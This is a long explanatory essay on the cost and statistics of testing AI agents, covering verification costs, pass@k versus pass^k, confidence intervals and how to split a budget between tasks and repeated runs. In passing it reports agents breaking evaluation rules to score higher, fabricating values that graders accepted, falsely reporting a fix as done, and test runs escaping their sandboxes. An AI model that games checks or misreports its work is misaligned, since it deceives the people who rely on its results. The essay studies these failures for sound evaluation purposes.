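Suppose a supervisor reads each of the shop's test conversations and decides whether the agent handled it well. At three minutes each and $30 an hour, grading a thousand runs costs $1,500 and takes 50 hours, so grading ten candidates with a thousand runs each takes 500 hours. Grading would cost more than three times as much as computing, and faster computers wouldn't speed it up.

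Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They give each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

More computing lowers the first cost but is not a factor in the second. An experienced checker needs less time but charges more, so hiring better experts may not lower the second cost either. The time until the result is known matters because someone remains responsible for any mistake until it is discovered. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a program won't compile, whereas an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good investment. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer, the shop may hear about it within a day, or the customer may never come back.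 MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary from Catalini's university, describes the time a person needs for checking as "fixed by biology".

Much of the checking doesn't need a person. A program can compare the shop's records with the correct outcome in a fraction of a second, and running it gets cheaper as computing does. Someone has to write the check, but only once per task, however many times the test runs.

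Catalini and colleagues have already allowed for this. In their model, once a check becomes something a machine can measure, such as a standard software test, it no longer counts as verification and joins the work that computing makes cheaper. Their claim covers only the checking that is left, which makes it hard to refute. It is also of little use to the shop until someone works out how much of the checking in refund handling is left, which is probably not very much. The shop can use its records to check whether the agent paid the right amount to the right customer, but not to settle whether it was fair to refuse someone who missed the deadline by a day because of a funeral.

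For questions of that kind, the shop could use a language model as the grader. PaperBench does this, and Hugging Face puts the cost at $66 per paper with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, and about $830 with the larger o1. Grading with o1 would cost about twice as much as the agent's own attempt, which is about $400. Catalini and colleagues also warn that AI systems that check others may share their blind spots and create false confidence. To guard against this, a supervisor could reread 50 of the thousand conversations, which would take two and a half hours instead of the 50 hours needed to reread them all. The number of errors missed would depend on how often the grader is wrong.

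Automatic grading can also shift work from the grader to the agent. Mathematicians need a lot of time to check a new proof written in ordinary language. A computer can check a Lean proof by itself, but the agent has to write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's conjectures, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a result that the original could just cite. Epoch AI saves money on checkers but spends some of it on computing.

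### Harm done by the test

Kapoor and colleagues found that agents in their tests sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card, but no passenger lost money because the airline was simulated. If the shop instead tested its candidates on real customers, the weak agent that succeeds 80% of the time would fail 200 requests in a thousand runs. At $20 per failure, the damage would be $4,000, about nine times the computing bill.

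A simulated payment system prevents this, which is a good reason to pay for one. But the simulation has to be properly sealed off. In 2026, several test runs at AI companies reached real organisations' systems. An agent with only a refund tool can do limited damage. An agent that has internet access and can write and run its own programs needs a much stronger enclosure, and a single escape could cost more than all the other runs combined.

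### Where "almost nothing" is true

The table compares four kinds of task whose environments already exist. The first two rows use Ndzomga's medians, which may be up to twice the true cost because of the error Liu found.

| Task | Computing for one run | Grading for one run | A thousand runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an airline booking | $0.44 | A program compares records, for almost nothing | About $440 |
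| Fix a software bug | $3.26 | A program runs the software's tests, for very little | About $3,300 |
| Settle an Erdős problem | Up to $300 | A program checks the proof, for very little | Up to $300,000 |
| Reproduce a research paper | About $400 | $66 for a language model | About $466,000 |

The second premise holds for tasks like those in the first row, which take minutes, have a correct outcome that is visible in a database, and don't let the agent affect anything outside the simulation. Most refund requests are like this. The premise holds less well for software bugs, where testing ten candidates would cost about $33,000, though a company that fixes thousands of bugs a year might find that worth paying. It is false for research, and for any task that needs a person's judgement on every run, the supervisor's $1.50 soon exceeds the cost of computing.

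Even for refunds, only repeating the same test is cheap. The shop can run the complaint about a lost receipt a thousand times for $440, but writing a thousand different complaints, at half an hour each, would cost $15,000 and take one person about three months.

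## What repeated runs show about an agent's consistency

Suppose a job candidate answers a hundred sample complaints and gets eighty right. She may not know how to handle certain kinds of complaint, in which case she would get the same twenty wrong next week. Or she may be careless, and next week's mistakes would fall on a different twenty. The employer could find out by giving her the same hundred complaints again, but she would remember them. An AI agent can be retested on the same complaints with no memory of the first test.

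### The success probability of one task

The shop can only estimate an agent's success probability on a task, *p*, by dividing the number of successes, *c*, by the number of runs, *n*. Eight successes in ten runs give an estimate of 80%, but an agent with a *p* of 60% or 90% could easily have produced the same result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of tests.

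The simplest formula for the interval breaks down when there are few runs. After ten successes in ten, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, as if the agent could never fail. A better formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p̂* is *c*/*n* and *z* is 1.96. For ten successes in ten, it gives 72% to 100%. A perfect score in ten runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent meets the shop's 95% bar. A thousand successes in a thousand runs would give 99.6% to 100%.

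AISI's tests of hacking ability show how wide these intervals can be. In 2026, AISI ran two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) on a cyber range, a practice network for agents to attack. One completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 11% to 60%. The other completed it in 6 of 10, which gives 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both checkpoints could have the same success probability, such as 45%.

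Two agents can differ in ability even when their intervals overlap slightly, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would split the nine at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Ten attempts each are therefore too few to tell which is better. With a hundred attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, and the difference would be clear.

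Three successes in ten runs do show that the first checkpoint can complete the attack. That may be almost all that someone worried about hackers needs to know, since a hacker can try again, but a shop that wants its refunds handled correctly needs to know how often the agent fails.

### Two agents with the same score

A shop might test two refund agents. Agent A always succeeds on 80% of the test tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. If the shop runs each task once, both score about 80%.

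Two measures separate them. The first, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. The second, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* runs succeed, averaged in the same way. If *p*ᵢ is the agent's success probability on task *i* and the runs are independent, then

pass@*k* = average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

pass^*k* = average of *p*ᵢᵏ

Bjarnason and colleagues trace pass@*k* to a 2021 paper on models that write code, and pass^*k* to τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that includes the airline tasks.

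| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task | 80% | 80% |
| pass^2 | 80% | 64% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| pass@2 | 80% | 96% |
| pass@8 | 80% | almost 100% |

Subtracting pass^*k* from pass@*k* gives the share of tasks on which *k* runs produce both successes and failures. With eight runs, that share is zero for A and 83% for B. The difference measures consistency better than pass^*k* alone, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent but has a pass^*k* of zero.

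If the shop gives each request to the agent once and never checks the work, A and B will mishandle the same number of refunds. A's advantage is that the shop can do something about its failures. If A fails whenever a customer paid with two cards, the shop can send those customers to a person and let A handle everyone else. This works only if the shop can recognise these requests when they arrive. If A's failures have nothing visible in common, knowing which test tasks it failed doesn't help with new ones.

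Nobody can sort B's failures this way, because any request may fail. B is also unfair in a way that A is not, since two customers with identical complaints would get different outcomes 32% of the time. But B can do every task, so if the shop can spot a failed attempt and undo it, a second attempt will probably work, whereas A will always fail again.

Pass^8 measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of the same task, not the chance that it serves eight different customers without a mistake. If eight customers bring different requests, picked at random, the chance that all eight go well is 0.8⁸, or 17%, for both agents.

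### Why average success rates cannot be multiplied

Someone who knows only that an agent succeeds 80% of the time might estimate its chance of succeeding twice on the same task as 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. That is right for B and wrong for A. A little algebra shows why. Let *p̄* be the average of *p* over all the tasks. The between-task variance, Var(*p*), is the average squared distance from *p̄*:

Var(*p*) = average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)² = average of *p*ᵢ² − 2*p̄* × *p̄* + *p̄*² = average of *p*ᵢ² − *p̄*²

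The average of *p*ᵢ² is pass^2, so

pass^2 = *p̄*² + Var(*p*)

For B, the variance is zero and pass^2 is 64%. For A, *p* is 0.2 above the average on 80% of tasks and 0.8 below it on the other 20%, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and pass^2 is 0.64 + 0.16 = 80%, as expected. The same steps show that pass@2 equals 1 − (1 − *p̄*)² − Var(*p*), so the variance raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

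Multiplying averages therefore makes pass^*k* too low and pass@*k* too high whenever an agent finds some tasks easier than others, and the error can be large for larger *k*. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, that fixed 34.4% of software bugs on an average run. Raising 0.344 to the fifth power predicts that it would fix 0.5% of bugs on all five attempts, but the actual pass^5 was 15.5%. The same method predicts at least one success in five attempts on 88% of bugs, but the actual pass@5 was 52.9%.

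A company that sees only a published average can't correct for this, because the average doesn't show how much results vary between runs. It has to run each task more than once or get results from someone who has.

### Eight successes in ten runs

Since nobody knows the true *p*ᵢ, testers have to estimate pass@*k* and pass^*k* from a limited number of runs. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the standard estimates are

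pass^*k*: C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@*k*: 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Testers then average the results over all the tasks. The first formula gives the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. The second gives the share that contain at least one.

Suppose the refund agent handles the complaint about a lost receipt correctly in 8 of 10 runs, and the shop wants to know pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut of putting 0.8 into *p*⁸ gives 16.8%.

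The shortcut treats the estimate of 80% as if it were exact. Suppose *p* really is 0.8, so the right answer is 16.8%. The number of successes will vary between sets of ten runs, and the shortcut turns seven, eight, nine and ten successes into estimates of 6%, 17%, 43% and 100%. Because the eighth power rises faster at higher values, lucky sets raise the estimate more than unlucky sets lower it. Over many sets, the shortcut averages 28.7%. The standard estimate is 0% for seven successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten, and it averages exactly 16.8%.

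So 2.2% is a poor estimate for the lost-receipt task alone, because the result of one run can move the estimate from 20% to 100%. The estimate is useful only when the shop averages it over many tasks, so that the high and low values balance. For a single task, the shop should report eight successes in ten, with an interval of 49% to 94%.

For pass@*k*, the shortcut's estimates are instead too low on average, so it makes an agent look more consistent than it is on both measures. The standard estimates avoid this bias but need at least *k* runs per task. A team that has run each task only five times, for example, can't get an unbiased estimate of pass^8.

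### How consistent agents are

Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bugs from real software projects. They paired each of three models with each of two scaffolds, tested each pairing at two temperatures, and had the agent attempt every bug ten times in each setting. Each setting therefore produced ten scores on the full benchmark, which would be identical if the agent were perfectly consistent. The best and worst of the ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. Developers often present an improvement of two or three points as progress, but a difference of that size can come from comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one.

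A total score hides most of an agent's inconsistency on single tasks, because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks cancel out. On 500 tasks, agent A would score exactly 80% every time. Agent B, whose results on single tasks are as unpredictable as an 80% average allows, would still usually score between 76.5% and 83.5%. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had total scores between 31.6% and 37.0%, but five runs would produce both successes and failures on 37% of the bugs.

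In one example, the Qwen3-32B model had to add a method to part of Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at a temperature of zero were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and fixed the problem. Differences usually begin earlier. When DeepSWE-preview ran with the researchers' own simple scaffold, the typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at the model's usual temperature, and at the 56th token at a temperature of zero.

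The scaffold can change an agent's consistency as much as its average performance. At a temperature of zero, the Devstral-2 model fixed 63.8% of bugs per run with the simple scaffold and 35.4% with R2E-Gym. But in five attempts with R2E-Gym, it fixed about 60% of the bugs at least once, so it could still fix most of them, but less reliably than with the simple scaffold.

Those three models are open and were well behind the leading commercial models of 2026, but more recent tests suggest that better models have the same problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five agents five times on each of 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs such as pricing financial options. They sorted the scores into passes, partial passes and failures. The share of tasks whose five scores didn't all fall in the same category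 ranged from 18% for the agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for the one with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In a larger set of 87 tasks, the Sonnet agent passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Someone who ran the benchmark once would have seen some of the other 12 pass and some fail, and couldn't have told which results would hold. An agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, got full marks on a task in one run, then failed it completely in all five repeats.

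Sediqin and colleagues also applied their method to 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. They used public results from five agents, three of them with newer models. Over five runs, between 27% and 42% of tasks gave mixed results, and 68 of the 180 first-run passes were followed by at least one failure. The agents' developers chose their own scaffolds and settings, so the comparison between models is rough. Newer models aren't always more consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench but more on Agents' Last Exam, where it gave mixed results on 38% of tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5.

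Five runs are also too few to measure consistency well. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all five runs 59% of the time and look perfectly dependable. In the Sonnet agent's first round of repeats, 25% of the 87 tasks gave mixed results. In a separate second round, on 50 of the same tasks, 46% did. Sediqin and colleagues conclude that a verdict from five runs is only a sample. The difference between rounds seems large for chance alone, though, and a change to the model on the provider's servers between them could have caused some of it.

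Agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing show the widest gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues ran one such agent, Agent S3 with OpenAI's GPT-5, ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark (*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, 2026). It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%.

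The table puts these results on one scale.

| Agent | Tasks | Runs per task | Always succeeds | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | Software bugs | 5 | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 with the simple scaffold | Software bugs | 5 | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Professional jobs | 5 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 72.4% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | Desktop tasks | 10 | about 36% | about 42% | about 22% |

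All four fall between A and B. Each has tasks it can be trusted with, tasks it seems unable to do, and others where the result is partly luck. The last row isn't quite comparable with the others because the "sometimes" column can only grow with more runs. If the shop's refund agent has the same pattern, a single test is most likely to mislead on tasks in the middle column.

### When the task is unclear

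Some of this variation comes from the instructions, not the agent. Suppose the shop asks an agent to refund a customer but doesn't say whether to use the original card or store credit. The agent might choose the card in one run and store credit in the next. A grader that accepts only the card will then mark the agent as inconsistent.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by rewriting the OSWorld instructions to state what the grader would check. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 61.2% to 67.3%, and for Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model, from 35.7% to 38.2%. Because the researchers took the extra detail from the grading programs, part of the gain may come from telling agents how to satisfy the grader. Much of the inconsistency remained even with the clearer instructions.

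Another experiment used a temperature of zero and software that adds numbers in a fixed order to try to remove the randomness. Two smaller models then succeeded in all three runs more often, but a third model's rate of doing so fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. Even with these settings, agents did not always repeat their successes. Cosmetic changes to the screen that did not affect the task lowered Claude's rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

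Giving agents a plan drawn from their own earlier runs had mixed results. After two rounds, GPT-5's score on the clarified tasks rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's score fell after the first round and ended about where it had started. The researchers suspect that Claude's plans gave incomplete advice because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, which made changes that their software for reviewing runs didn't detect.

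If an agent's results on a task are mixed across repeated runs, a shop has reason to reread its instructions before rejecting the agent. If two reasonable employees would also handle the request differently, the shop's refund policy has a gap.

### The same mistake every time

Repeated runs can also show that a failure isn't bad luck. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks modelled on projects to improve quality in factories. An agent analyses production data in stages, and a statistical check at each stage determines whether it should continue, switch to a different analysis or stop. For example, if a control chart shows that a production process is unstable, there is no point in calculating how well the process keeps within its tolerances, because the answer will soon be out of date.

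Thirteen agents attempted every task three times. Depending on the agent, they succeeded at least once on 23% to 37% of tasks and all three times on 10% to 29%. The 18 tasks that required a switch to a different analysis were much harder. Eleven of the thirteen agents solved none of these tasks in all three attempts, and the best agent solved two of them in all three.

Three failures in three runs are weak evidence about one task, since the 95% interval for the success probability still reaches 56%. But here the same mistake appeared across tasks and agents. In 234 first attempts at the 18 tasks, agents calculated the meaningless figure 216 times after the control chart had ruled it out, and they completed the correct route only six times. Ignorance doesn't explain all such errors. Across the whole benchmark, Peng and colleagues found 174 cases in which an agent correctly reported that a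 check had failed and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

The scoring is strict, because an agent fails if it performs the forbidden calculation, even if it leaves the result out of its report. Quality-control experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or switched, which is still high but well below the rate in the automatic scores.

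Another attempt rarely fixes a mistake like this, but changing the agent might. Peng and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that a justified stop counts as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at points where it should not continue rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy where it should not continue stayed at 23%. A shop whose agent always gets one kind of refund wrong can also try changing the instructions, but it should then rerun the tasks the agent used to get right, because an agent with new instructions is a new candidate.

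### When variation is useful

Agent A may not always be a better choice for a shop than agent B, because an agent that varies can succeed on a later attempt after failing its first. This is useful if something can recognise the success. When Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts at the Erdős problems, the failed attempts cost money but did no other harm, because a computer checked every proof.

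Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured how much making a few attempts improved results in their flight-delay task. They scored each program by the chance that it would rank a late flight as riskier than one that left on time. The starting program scored 0.7148. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt, nearly as much as switching to a larger model did.

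Only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on data set aside for evaluation, and these had to be discarded first. They included the seven highest scores. The best rule-breaking run scored 0.8293, and the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695. Anyone who kept only the highest-scoring run would therefore have selected one that broke the rules. Making more attempts also increases the chance that one of them will exploit a weakness in the checker.

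Many graders have such weaknesses. Sediqin and colleagues looked at how agents had reached their answers in Agents' Last Exam. They found the agent had copied or made up a value it was supposed to calculate in 10 of 21 passes with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 of 22 with Claude Opus 5. The grader had accepted all 11 because the values were right.

An agent's opinion of its own work can't replace a checker. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work that spans several business programs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It set out to correct the date but moved on without checking that the correction had worked. Its final report gave the date as 20 March, although the record still showed 19 March.

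How good the checker has to be depends on whether the agent is more like A or B. Suppose a checker accepts every correct refund and, by mistake, 10% of wrong ones. The shop reruns the agent until the checker accepts a result, up to eight times. If *f* is the share of wrong results that the checker accepts, and its mistakes on different attempts are independent, the share of accepted results that are correct is about

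*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

For B, that is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 97.6%. Retries have reduced its failure rate from one customer in five to about one in forty.

The same policy only makes A's results worse. A can't handle 20% of requests. Every attempt at these is wrong, and each has a 10% chance of getting past the checker. With one attempt, the checker catches 90% of these mistakes, and the shop can pass those requests to a person. With eight attempts, a wrong result gets through on 57% of these requests. The share of all customers who receive a wrong refund rises from 2% to about 11%, and no additional customer receives a correct one.

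Real agents are a mixture of A and B, so the shop should set the number of retries for each kind of request. A few retries make sense for kinds that had mixed results in its repeated tests, but if every run failed, the shop should send requests of that kind to a person after the first rejection.

Retries may help less with long jobs. Shi and colleagues gave four models three attempts at each task, and the average best score for partial progress rose by about 8 points. But even the strongest model finished fewer than 4% of the tasks completely. They point out that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 12 steps right has only a 54% chance of getting them all right, assuming the steps are independent. Checking and redoing a single step usually takes less work than restarting the whole job, if the checker can tell which step went wrong.

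Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that telling the agent what it did wrong also helps. They allowed up to five retries, with a simulated user who knew whether the attempt had met the grader's criteria. When the agent learned only that it had failed, Kimi's rate of three successes out of three rose from 35.7% to 49.6%. When the simulated user explained why the attempt didn't meet the criteria, the rate rose to 63.4%. A real checker would seldom know as much as the simulated user did.

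All of this assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effects. A programmer can discard a bad bug fix, but an agent that refunds the wrong customer can't recover the money by trying again. The shop could make failed attempts harmless by having the agent prepare each refund and releasing the payment only after a check. If the agent pays refunds directly, only its first attempt at each refund counts, and a high pass@*k* doesn't help a customer whose refund went wrong.

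## More runs or more tasks: how precision is bought

The third premise in the argument from repetition is that a firm can learn an agent's performance on the test as precisely as it likes. This is true for a single task. If an agent handles the complaint about a lost receipt correctly 80% of the time, a thousand runs will normally give a figure within 2.5 percentage points of that. But customers also write about late parcels, wrong sizes and broken lamps. The shop can't write every complaint it might receive, so it tests a sample, and repeating the runs doesn't make that sample larger.

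### Two things a score can measure

The American standards agency NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-3. The report separates two quantities that testers often confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is average success on the exact tasks in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is average success on all the similar tasks that the test could have included.

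Benchmark accuracy is enough when nothing outside the test matters. Someone who asks how many of 68 Erdős problems an agent can solve doesn't need to imagine a different 68. The shop needs generalized accuracy, because next month's customers won't send the 50 complaints it wrote. (Even this helps only if their requests resemble the ones the shop sampled from, which is the fourth premise.)

The choice can change whether two models appear to differ. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this kind of problem in the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking, whose confidence intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. For four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, those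 intervals do not overlap. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### One formula with two parts

Suppose the shop picks *T* tasks at random and runs an agent *K* times on each. The measured success rate on task *i* is the true success probability *p*ᵢ plus random error. A single run, scored 0 or 1, has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so the average of *K* independent runs has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*K*.

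Let *V*ᵣ be the run-to-run variance, meaning the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all tasks, and let *V*ₜ be the between-task variance. The luck averages out to zero on every task, whether the task is hard or easy, so the two variances simply add up. The result for a randomly chosen task has a variance of *V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ/*K*. Averaging over *T* tasks divides this by *T*:

variance of the average score = *V*ₜ/*T* + *V*ᵣ/(*TK*)

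The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically is from the true value. Adding tasks reduces both parts of the formula, but adding runs per task reduces only the second.

For agent A, which always passes or always fails a given task, *V*ₜ is 0.16 and *V*ᵣ is zero. For agent B, which has an 80% chance of passing every task, *V*ₜ is zero and *V*ᵣ is 0.16. On 50 tasks, A's standard error is 5.7 points no matter how many times the shop repeats them, because each repeat gives the same result. B's standard error falls from 5.7 points with one run per task to 1.8 with ten and 0.2 with a thousand. So if "performance on the test" means generalized accuracy, the third premise is true of agent B but not of agent A.

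A similar contrast appears in NIST's data. The models it tested averaged about 83% both at solving word problems about simple tables and at judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their scores varied less across repeated runs of the same question but more from one question to another.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case between the two extremes, in which success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. *V*ₜ is then 1/12. The average of *p* is 1/2 and the average of *p*² is 1/3, so *V*ᵣ is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one run per task, the variance for each task is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. A second run halves the *V*ᵣ term and brings the total to 1/6, a third less than with one run. Four runs bring it to 1/8, half the one-run variance. Unlimited runs would still leave 1/12, so repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance.

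For a test of 50 such tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points with one run per task, 5.8 with two and 5.0 with four. More runs bring it closer to 4.1 but never below, and at 4.1 the 95% confidence interval still extends 8 points in each direction. One run on each of 150 tasks gives the same precision as unlimited runs on 50.

With a thousand runs on one task, the shop had less than a 0.1% chance of rejecting the strong agent, which succeeds 97% of the time. Suppose instead that an agent averages 97% over all refund requests, with *V*ₜ and *V*ᵣ equal, and the shop divides the thousand runs among 50 tasks, with 20 runs on each. The standard error is then 1.7 points, and the agent has roughly a one-in-eight chance of scoring below the 95% bar. If the shop runs the agent once on each of a thousand different tasks, the standard error is 0.5 points and the chance of a false rejection is again under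 0.1%.

A shop that treats its thousand runs as a thousand independent results will get the wrong margin of error. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They had 16 models write programs for 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding, with five runs per problem under each of two sets of instructions. Confidence intervals that pooled all the runs were typically half as wide as they should have been for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, they were about twice as wide as they should have been, because pooling counts differences in difficulty between problems as random variation. Miller's remedy is to average the runs on each task first, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages.

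Going from one run per problem to unlimited runs divides the variance by 1 + *V*ᵣ/*V*ₜ. This factor is 3 in Miller's example, but Zhou and colleagues found that it was only 1.34 for the median model in their data. Unlimited repetition would make that model's confidence interval 14% narrower, and the most variable model's 23% narrower. On about 80% of their problems, all five runs had the same result.

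These models wrote each program in one go at a low temperature of 0.3. Agents that work through many steps are probably less consistent. Two of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested on software bugs gave mixed results more often than these models did, so repeating runs should help somewhat more with such agents.

Miller warns that lowering the temperature to remove *V*ᵣ can turn run-to-run variance into between-task variance. On a true-or-false test, for example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. *V*ᵣ falls to zero, but *V*ₜ rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which raises the lowest possible standard error on 50 questions from 4.1 to 7.1 percentage points.

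### How to split a budget

If tasks cost nothing to write, the shop should never repeat one, because a run on a new task always adds at least as much precision as a repeat. Repeating pays because tasks cost money. Let *c*ₜ be the cost of a new task and *c*ᵣ the cost of one run. A budget of *M* then pays for *M*/(*c*ₜ + *Kc*ᵣ) tasks, and the variance of the average score is

(*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ/*K*) × (*c*ₜ + *Kc*ᵣ) / *M*

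Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which depend on *K*. The term *KV*ₜ*c*ᵣ grows with *K* because money spent on repeats leaves less for tasks. The term *V*ᵣ*c*ₜ/*K* shrinks because repeats average out luck. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*K* = √((*V*ᵣ/*V*ₜ) × (*c*ₜ/*c*ᵣ))

The total budget doesn't appear in this formula, so an evaluator with more money should write more tasks and keep the number of runs per task the same.

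In Miller's example, *V*ᵣ/*V*ₜ is 2. If a task costs $200 and a run costs $1, the best *K* is √(2 × 200) = 20. The table shows what an $11,000 budget achieves with other values of *K*.

| Runs per task | Tasks the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 53 | 4.7 points |
| 10 | 52 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.3 points |
| 40 | 45 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 36 | 4.9 points |
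| 1,000 | 9 | 9.6 points |

Anything from 10 to 40 runs per task gives almost as much precision as 20, so the shop needs only a rough idea of the variances and costs. A thousand runs per task gives less precision than one, because the shop can then afford only nine tasks.

If a task and a run cost the same, the best *K* is √2, or about 1.4 runs per task. *K* has to be a whole number, so the shop can choose one or two, which give exactly the same precision in this example. For the more consistent models that Zhou and colleagues tested, repeating runs is worthwhile only when a task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Even when a task costs 200 times as much, the best *K* calculated from their figures is seven or eight.

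At the earlier estimates of $15 to write a refund task and 44 cents to run it, the formula gives about eight runs per task for a single candidate, assuming difficulty is as evenly spread as in Miller's example. Ten candidates can all use the same tasks, so the cost of writing a task falls to $1.50 per candidate, and the best number of runs per task falls to two or three for each candidate.

The shop can estimate *V*ᵣ and *V*ₜ from a small trial. If it runs every task twice, *V*ᵣ is about half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. Suppose an agent succeeds twice on 30 of 50 tasks, fails twice on 10 and succeeds once on the other 10. Then *V*ᵣ is about 0.10. The two variances add up to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average success rate. Here that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves about 0.11 for *V*ₜ. At the shop's prices, the best number of runs for one such agent is five or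 six.

With only one run per task, the shop could still calculate a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but it couldn't separate the two variances. Zhou and colleagues think separating them is the main reason to repeat problems like theirs, and they find that two or three runs are enough.

The shop doesn't have to repeat every task either. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider a tester who wants a model's average over five planned runs on each of 880 coding tasks but can make only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If the model gets the same result every time it runs a given task, one run per task gives exactly the right average, but the tester can't know that it is right because the other runs might have ended differently.

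Their solution is to run every task once, then run 220 of them a second time, chosen at random before seeing any results. If few of the pairs disagree, second runs of the other tasks would probably have agreed too, and the interval can be narrow. They tried this on recorded results from 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. In 15 of the 16, the intervals were narrower on average than with 1,100 runs picked at random from the whole set, and the median reduction was 30.6%.

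When all runs of a task agree, repeating a fixed share of the tasks also makes the interval shrink faster as the test grows. Doubling the number of tasks then halves the interval's width, instead of cutting it by the usual 29%. These intervals are for benchmark accuracy, though, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of these 880 tasks.

### Levels and differences

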